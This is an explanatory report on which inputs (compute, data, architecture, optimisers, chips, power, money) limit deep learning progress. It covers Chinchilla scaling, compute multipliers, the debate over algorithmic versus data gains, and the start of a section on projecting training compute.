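# Rate-limiting inputs to deep learning progress and how to forecast where progress will slow

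## The inputs to a deep learning model and how quickly each can change

In deep learning, a computer learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Deep learning underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as systems that recognise images and speech. Its progress depends on the design of the models, the examples they learn from, chips, electricity, money, skilled people and time. A research team can change some of these inputs in an afternoon, while others take years to expand. To predict when progress might slow, forecasters look for the rate-limiting input, the one whose short supply limits the pace of progress at a given time.

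### What training consumes

A deep learning model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers that the network multiplies by are its parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets their values. The model reads text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. During training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more likely. The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into these adjustments. The architecture is the way the multiplications fit together, and nearly all large language models use one called the transformer.

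Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*CWM* (2025), a report on a model that writes code, gives a short derivation of the 6. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The program then works backward from the error to find the nudges. This takes about twice as many operations, because the program has to compute how the error depends on both the parameters and the values that flowed into them. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

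The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, and only those count towards the training compute. By the rule, training therefore took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule leaves out the compute for attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that this compute is small for short texts, but it grows with the length of the text. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some fifty times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

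Training compute is the compute used to train the model itself. Developers also use compute for experiments. R&D compute includes both but excludes the compute used to serve users.

### Why more of one input brings less and less

Researchers score a language model in training by its loss: the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

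L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss is a fixed amount E, plus an amount that shrinks as the model grows, plus an amount that shrinks as the training text grows. E represents the unpredictability of language, since even a perfect model could not know exactly what a person will write next. The formula is named after Chinchilla, the model that the team trained to test its conclusions.

The team's published constants were inaccurate because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these constants give a loss of 1.974.

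Multiplying the parameters by ten while keeping the text the same lowers the loss by 0.045, to 1.929. A second tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.020, and all further increases can lower it by at most another 0.016. The data term is unchanged, so the loss can never go below 1.892. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten, which takes a hundred times the original compute, brings the loss to 1.886, lower than an infinitely large model could reach on the original text. Similarly, adding text without enlarging the model can never bring the loss below 1.899.

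The same formula gives the best split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens, which is where a one per cent increase in either would lower the loss by the same amount, that is, where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Since C = 6ND, the best N is proportional to C^(β/(α + β)). With the corrected constants that power is 0.51, so parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal. Besiroglu and colleagues put that ratio at around 20.

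Before 2022, developers followed advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using ten times as much compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with this advice to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the updates to the model's parameters changes during training. The earlier team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

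*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's errors grew as the gap widened between the small runs used to fit it and the large runs it had to predict. The third decimal in the example above is therefore not very reliable, but the flattening does not depend on it. Developers also do not always want the ratio of 20. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and many developers train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

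### Fast, slow and binding inputs

Chips, power and money determine how large C can be, although they do not appear in the formula. The architecture and optimiser affect the formula's constants. Forecasters express the gain from a better method or dataset as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If a new optimiser reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, its multiplier is 3, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with it counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

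These inputs differ greatly in lead time, the delay between deciding to expand an input and being able to use more of it. A research team can change a fast input within days or weeks at little cost, while the supply of a slow input takes months or years to expand.

| Input | What a change or expansion involves | Typical lead time | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Rewriting code, running tests | Days to weeks | Fast |
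| Optimiser | Rewriting code, running tests | Days to weeks | Fast |
| Data | Filtering text already in hand | Days to weeks | Fast |
| | Waiting for people to write more | Years | Slow |
| Chips | Building a factory and raising its output | 3 to 5 years | Slow |
| Power | Building a gigawatt-scale data centre | About 2 years | Slow |
| Money | Raising funds, then showing returns | Months to years | Slow |
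| Researchers | Hiring trained people | Months | Slow |
| | Training new ones | Years | Slow |
| Calendar time | Nothing can expand it | None | Fixed |

The chip figure comes from C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In remarks that SemiWiki published, Wei said a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". The data centre figure is from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of text and will grow by only 50% by 2030.

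Funding can grow faster than buildings can be constructed. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that investors tend to fund one expansion and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next. Larger projects also have longer lead times.

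Calendar time differs from the other inputs because developers can only choose how much of it to give to one training run. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It also finds that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can overtake them by using better chips and methods.

A slow input is not necessarily the one that limits progress. Chemists call the slowest step in a chain of reactions the rate-limiting step because it sets the speed of the whole chain. Laundry works the same way. If a washing machine takes half an hour per load and a dryer takes an hour, a household can finish one load an hour. A second washing machine would only add to the pile of wet clothes, but a second dryer would double the output to two loads an hour. A third dryer would add nothing, because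 the washing machine would then be the limit.

The binding input, like the dryer in the laundry, is the one whose shortage currently limits progress, so adding more of the others helps little. The binding input can change, as it did when the second dryer arrived. The limit is softer in deep learning than in the laundry, since extra parameters still lower the loss a little when text is scarce. Forecasters mostly look for the binding input among those that change slowly, reasoning that a team can soon fix a shortage of any input that can change quickly.

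That reasoning overlooks the time needed to discover new methods. "Fast" describes only how quickly a team can adopt an existing method, such as a known optimiser, which it can install in a day. Nobody can schedule the discovery of a better optimiser. The rate of discovery depends on researchers and on compute for experiments, and both are slow to change.

### Where the distinction comes from

In 2016 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that data had been the limiting factor in artificial intelligence. Wissner-Gross dated the main algorithm and dataset behind six well-known advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015. On average, the algorithms were about eighteen years old at the time of the advance, and the datasets were less than three years old. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, used a variant of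 a twenty-year-old algorithm and a collection of documents updated a year earlier.

Six hand-picked successes are weak evidence. The list omits datasets that led nowhere, and computers became far faster during the same eighteen years, so a lack of computing power may have held the algorithms back as much as a lack of data. Some of the datasets also defined the task, which made a short gap between dataset and success almost inevitable. For example, no program could master a standard set of Atari games before somebody had assembled it. The argument still has followers, and Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* applies it to language models, crediting each of four big breakthroughs to a new source of data.

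Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that compute matters most. Researchers tend to plan as if the computing power available to them were constant. That is nearly true over the length of one project, so building human knowledge into a program looks like the best way to improve it. Over a longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it perform better. In 1997, a chess program built on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. Algorithms still matter in Sutton's account, since search and learning are algorithms, but his cases suggest judging a method by how well it could use more compute than is available today.

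In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had used to read handwritten digits, one of the first practical uses of deep learning. It had about 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. The original took three days to train on a workstation and got 5.00% of its test images wrong. Karpathy's copy, which used similar images because the originals no longer existed, took about 90 seconds to train on a laptop and got 4.09% wrong. He then added methods from the following three decades, one on top of another, without changing the size of the network.

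| Version of the network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
| + modern loss function | 4.38% |
| + modern optimiser | 3.59% |
| + random one-pixel shifts of the training images | 2.19% |
| + dropout (randomly silencing parts of the network) and a simpler activation function | 1.59% |
| + about seven times as many training images | 1.25% |
| 1989 methods with about seven times as many images | 2.74% |

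Better methods cut the errors by about 60%, and more data alone cut them by a third, which suggests that fast inputs matter a great deal. However, the improved version needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly twelve days in 1989. Karpathy then tried several more ideas without much success, and concluded that further large gains would have needed a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. The test had 2,007 images, so the last improvement, from 1.59% to 1.25%, means only eight fewer misclassified digits.

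In a follow-up post, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy concluded that computing infrastructure and software had capped progress for decades. His example was AlexNet, the network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012. LeCun would have recognised its design in 1989. The difference by 2012 was the supply of fast chips, large hard drives and labelled photographs, produced by thousands of engineers whom nobody credits with the breakthrough. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, likewise wrote that the available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced research. Wissner-Gross, Sutton and Karpathy disagree about whether data or compute mattered most, but all three say progress was limited by something slower to change than the design of the network.

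### What counts as a slowdown

People use the word "slowdown" for three different events: an input grows more slowly, capability grows more slowly, or capability stops growing. Each needs its own forecast. Epoch AI's figures for late 2026 show growth in one input slowing while, over much the same period, capability growth sped up. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one number, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year.

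The choice of measure can also make progress appear to slow. In the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute, if split well between model size and training data, removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. The first tenfold increase beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.053 and the next by 0.035. A chart of loss would therefore appear to show slowing progress even if the trend continued exactly as the formula predicts.

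Forecasters quote growth sometimes as a factor per year and sometimes as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so it doubles every 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 = 5.2 months. Growth of 2.5 times a year means doubling every 9 months. Price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of AI hardware buys, has improved by 1.49 times a year since 2023 and doubles every 21 months. In the other direction, a doubling time of T months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year.

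Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated from about 15 models that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120 models and found a doubling time closer to six months. Compute grows about 11.5 times a year at the first rate and 4 times at the second, so over five years the two projections differ by a factor of 200.

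## Measuring how much architecture and optimiser changes contribute

A forecaster can project training compute by counting chips and FLOP. Better methods can't be counted this way, so researchers measure them by the compute they save. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the compute multiplier as a function f(C) of the compute C that the old method needs, because some methods save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones.

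Researchers estimate multipliers in two ways. They can compare released models to find how much less compute the newer ones needed for the same performance, or they can run a controlled experiment, training two models that differ in a single component. Comparisons of released models suggest that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls several-fold every year, whereas most single components give a one-time reduction of less than half.

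### Comparing released models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on standard text collections. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let the effective numbers of parameters and tokens grow with time:

N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are fitted growth rates. The formula treats a newer model as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years. The preferred fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At the 8.4-month rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

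In February 2026 one of the paper's lead authors, Anson Ho, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI. Their error ranges extend from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. That guess includes post-training, the stage in which a model already trained on text is trained further to answer questions and solve problems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, taken from a single 2024 study.

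The estimates vary so much partly because the data are thin. The simplest method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it and draw a line through their training compute over time. With few models, the result can be badly wrong. In Ho's example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

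Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. But developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, so some of the gains attributed to the passage of time can actually be due to compute. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of their estimate.

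*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how compute, release period and developer each affected the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in less than two years. The differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Even after removing the effects of developer and date, the most efficient tenth of the main developers' models used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth.

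Some of these gains also come from uncounted compute. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train that model. Estimates usually include only the small model's training, so distillation looks like an enormous improvement in method, even though building the small model required training the large one first.

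Ho doubts that algorithms alone improve tenfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have grown a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

### Swapping one component at a time

Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems because the researcher knows exactly what changed. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

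| Newer component | Older component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |
| Rescaling values before each block | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.7 to 1.9 |

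Multiplying these gains together can overstate their combined effect. If the gains multiplied, undoing four of the improvements at once would have raised the compute requirement 3.43 times, but it rose only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than an original Model T because the old engine does not suit the new parts, so anyone who judged the modern engine by that test would overrate it. They also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later papers that compare several methods.

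*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes similar tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a multiplier of about 3.5. FlashAttention speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of memory. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, it doesn't reduce the number of operations. The 3.5 therefore probably includes a saving that a count of FLOP would miss.

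Many papers report that a new optimiser achieves a twofold gain over AdamW, the usual choice for language models. AdamW gives every parameter its own step size, based on running averages of past gradients. Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP adjust whole matrices of parameters together. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers, each tuned separately, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. No optimiser's gain over a well-tuned AdamW exceeded 1.4 times, and the gain from the best ones shrank to 1.1 times for the largest models.

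Wen and colleagues traced much of the claimed gain to weak baselines. Several earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. The ranking of optimisers could also flip late in training, so comparisons of half-finished runs were misleading.

Other teams dispute that the gain shrinks as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady gain of about 1.4 times for models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the learning rate and other settings are adjusted for model size by suitable rules. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon, and this ratio stayed roughly constant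 as the number of tokens per parameter rose. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the sequel to the benchmark, reports a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters and 20% to 30% for a modified version, with the gap widening in longer runs.

Whichever team is right, the saving is small compared with the growth of compute. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a multiplier of 1.4 equals roughly two and a half months of that growth.

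### Gains that grow with scale

If most components save so little, the large gains in comparisons of released models must come from somewhere else. Gundlach and colleagues found that one source was the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a leading architecture for language before 2017. It reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

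The team trained both architectures at a range of small sizes. To reach a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed 6.28 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute, it needed 26 times less. For each architecture they then fitted the curve

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−k)

and found k = 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger k means that loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how the multiplier changes with scale:

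C_LSTM / C_transformer ∝ C_transformer^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C_transformer^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Improvements to the transformer since 2017 had no comparable effect. An old-style transformer had a k of 0.089, so its curve is almost parallel to the modern transformer's.

Gundlach and colleagues identified another gain that depends on scale, Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and text. Using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, they calculated that the correction reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the same calculation gives a reduction of slightly less than fivefold.

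The paper's total gain over an LSTM, extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, is 21,400-fold. The move to the transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and the rebalancing for a factor of nearly 10, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for everything else. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 91% of the gain to the two large changes, calculated as a share of the gain's logarithm, as is usual for factors that multiply.

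The headline figure depends on a very long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the curve has to hold across a further millionfold increase in compute. The paper bases its 2025 frontier of 2 × 10²³ FLOP on the trend among notable models, but Grok 4 used about 2,500 times more. The authors also acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time scaling LSTMs.

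Small errors in the slopes have large effects at that distance. The paper's sensitivity analysis starts from a 3,360-fold gain for 2023, lower than the 6,930-fold gain in its abstract. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, gives gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If that loss is not held fixed, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

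Scale dependence also makes a yearly rate of progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers with the same design and ever more compute. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the gap widens with scale, but not at all when measured against a simpler transformer. The comparison with LSTMs would therefore show rapid progress even if researchers had stopped inventing anything.

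Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that, at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, compute efficiency would have improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the transformer. Slower growth in compute would therefore reduce measured software progress even if researchers kept finding new methods as quickly as before.

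The paper may understate the role of scale. It assigns a fixed multiplier of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which divide parts of the network into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports training more than 300 models to study this design, then one with 17.5 billion parameters that matched a conventional model using less than a seventh of the compute. Forethought cites another estimate, of a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both estimates the advantage grows with compute, though at different rates.

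### Data or model design

Better data is the other main candidate for explaining the missing gains. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully processed and often synthetic text that closely matches the tasks they want models to perform. Millidge's example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which far outperforms Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 despite having a nearly identical architecture. Ho considers this the best argument that data is important, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs.

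As a test, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. In 2026 a group of researchers ran an experiment like this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (an architecture with its optimiser and training settings) and a public dataset. The earliest pair was GPT-2 and OpenWebText, a collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest paired OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more heavily filtered collection.

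The researchers trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They could not compare losses because the datasets differ in how predictable they are, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and the newer recipes gave 3.7.

The result supports Millidge's claim for small models and this kind of test. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains in compute efficiency overlap more than that figure suggests. If they multiplied, the newest recipe and dataset together would have been about 44 times as efficient as the oldest. The measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

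The choice of test also influenced the outcome. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that mixes scientific papers, legal opinions and code with other text, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because much of that material did not help with multiple-choice questions about ordinary English. A test of programming might have ranked the datasets differently. The researchers also could do only limited tuning of each recipe, and they did not study synthetic text or data that developers buy from experts. Nearly all the datasets were selected from the same crawl of the web, and better selection from a finite stock of text can bring only limited gains.

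Their most important caveat is scale. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may be able to learn from almost anything. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough compute, not filtering at all worked best, and that large, well-trained models even gained from text that seemed low-quality. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a weaker effect in the same direction. At small compute budgets, keeping only the best 3% of a web collection worked well. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, it predicted that keeping the best 10% of one collection and 30% of another would be optimal.

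The data multiplier of 12.0 may therefore shrink in frontier training runs, while the multiplier for model design may grow. The experiment started from GPT-2, which already used the transformer, so it left out the gain from switching to that architecture. It also tested later architectures at a scale where they were unlikely to show an advantage. The ratio of about three to one in favour of data at 10¹⁹ FLOP is weak evidence for the ratio at 10²⁶ FLOP.

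The experiment is also consistent with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who explain most of the historical gain without appealing to new data. They measured models' loss when predicting a fixed collection of text, which misses most of the benefit of training on text closer to a particular task. A better dataset can raise exam scores considerably while hardly changing that loss.

### Byrnes's breakdown

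AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the phrase "algorithmic progress" covers five different things. The first is improvements to the core learning algorithm. These include the transformer, and Byrnes estimates that all the others since 2018 together gave less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. The second is methods that let models handle long texts, which are probably very important but hard to express as a multiplier. The third is engineering optimisations that make better use of particular chips, and the fourth is better data, including distillation from stronger models. The fifth is new kinds of training, such as learning to reason through problems, which give models abilities that more compute with the old methods might not have produced.

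Byrnes expects engineering optimisations to reach a limit, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. They can also lead forecasters to count the same gain twice. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If engineers raise it back to 60%, they may record a multiplier of 1.5. A forecaster who already counts the additional chips should not also apply that multiplier.

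Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, double counted in this way when he estimated in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and occasionally of about 10. Amodei has evidence that outsiders lack, while Byrnes has no experience of training language models and presents the breakdown as a rough attempt. Amodei's figure may also include gains from better data.

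As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a program by Karpathy that trains a model as capable as GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 in 2019, some 600 times more. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering optimisations 2.5 and better data 8. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that the breakdown is plausible. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or a little less than twofold a year.

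A reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including new forms of attention, finer-grained experts and the Muon optimiser. A co-author of the Gundlach paper answered that it covers only the period up to the first half of 2023. The list is a reason to be wary of applying the paper's small multipliers to 2026, but it doesn't show how much each method saves. Byrnes later raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5x to its present level of up to 10x.

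The reply also points out that Gopher, a 2021 model family, used about a tenth of the compute to match two 2023 families on a test of everyday reasoning, and that no published algorithm explains the difference. Byrnes suspects that the training data does. Gopher's training collection contained 2.1 terabytes of books, about twenty times as much book text as the later models' dataset. Nobody has separated the effect of the data from that of better tuning at DeepMind, which built Gopher.

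### The case for model research

Most component swaps give small gains, but model research still matters because a few rare changes provide most of the benefit. The average multiplier is therefore a poor measure of its importance. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold. An architecture that improved on the transformer's scaling slope in the same way could help more than years of better data filtering, and its advantage would increase as training runs grew.

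Such methods are also hard to detect in small experiments. One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and it seemed to offer little. It became valuable once models were large enough to run short of memory. Developers of several large models had adopted it, but in Josephson's tests it saved no training compute.

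Much model research makes large training runs possible, a contribution that a compute multiplier doesn't measure at all. As models and chip clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can spend much of their time waiting for data. The researchers who compared recipes with datasets thought model research contributed most by solving these problems in the period they studied. They likened the small models of 2019 to sailboats that had to choose their cargo carefully, and today's models to container ships that can carry almost anything.

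A calculation of compute multipliers would show almost no progress from five years of engineering that let developers train on many more chips at once. According to the reply to Byrnes, a 2019 training program used 30% of a single chip's capacity, and in 2024 Meta used 38% to 43% while coordinating 16,000 chips for Llama 3.1. Without that engineering, a developer could have bought the 16,000 chips but used much less of their capacity.

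DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of better methods substituting for compute. Export controls limited the company's access to the most advanced chips, yet it trained a frontier model in 2.788 million chip-hours. The final run for the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes the savings to a mixture-of-experts design, a more memory-efficient form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. The elevenfold difference does not isolate the effect of these methods, because the two companies also used different data, but it is far larger than the gain from any single swap in the controlled experiments. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most effective methods work best at large scale, so a developer with very little compute could not have gained as much from them.

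Progress may therefore depend heavily on how often researchers have such ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an "age of research" in which ideas would again be scarce. If he is right, the supply of ideas could be the rate-limiting input, and forecasters can't measure it by counting chips or tokens.

Evidence from frontier models so far suggests that compute has contributed more than better methods. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models in their data to training compute, which they estimate grew nearly 5,000-fold between the leading models of 2023 and early 2025. They found that better methods mattered much more for small models, where the compute needed for a modest score fell at least 50-fold. Their data end in March 2025 and largely miss the gains from training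 models to reason. Their analysis also cannot separate the effect of compute from that of the methods that allowed developers to use so much of it.

Past progress gives little basis for predicting when the next large idea will come. Gundlach and colleagues found only two changes with a large scale-dependent effect in more than a decade, too few to establish a rate. One of them, the 2022 rebalancing of parameters and text, corrected a mistake in earlier advice, so developers can gain from it only once.

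## Projecting compute from spending, chip supply and construction times

Forecasters can estimate much of the compute that will exist in 2028, because companies have to order chips and start building data centers years in advance, but they can't predict when the next advance as important as the transformer will come. To project compute, they split the growth of the largest training runs into separate factors and estimate how long each can keep growing.

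### Why the largest training runs grow

The compute used in a training run is the product of five factors:

C = S × P × u × h × t

S is the cost of the developer's hardware in dollars, and P is its price-performance in FLOP per second per dollar. The run uses a share u of that hardware for t seconds, with utilisation h, the fraction of the chips' top speed that the run achieves.

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates the compute available from the data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Its planned 400,000 to 500,000 chips would have a combined top speed of about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation for 3.5 months, or 9.2 million seconds, they could perform 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

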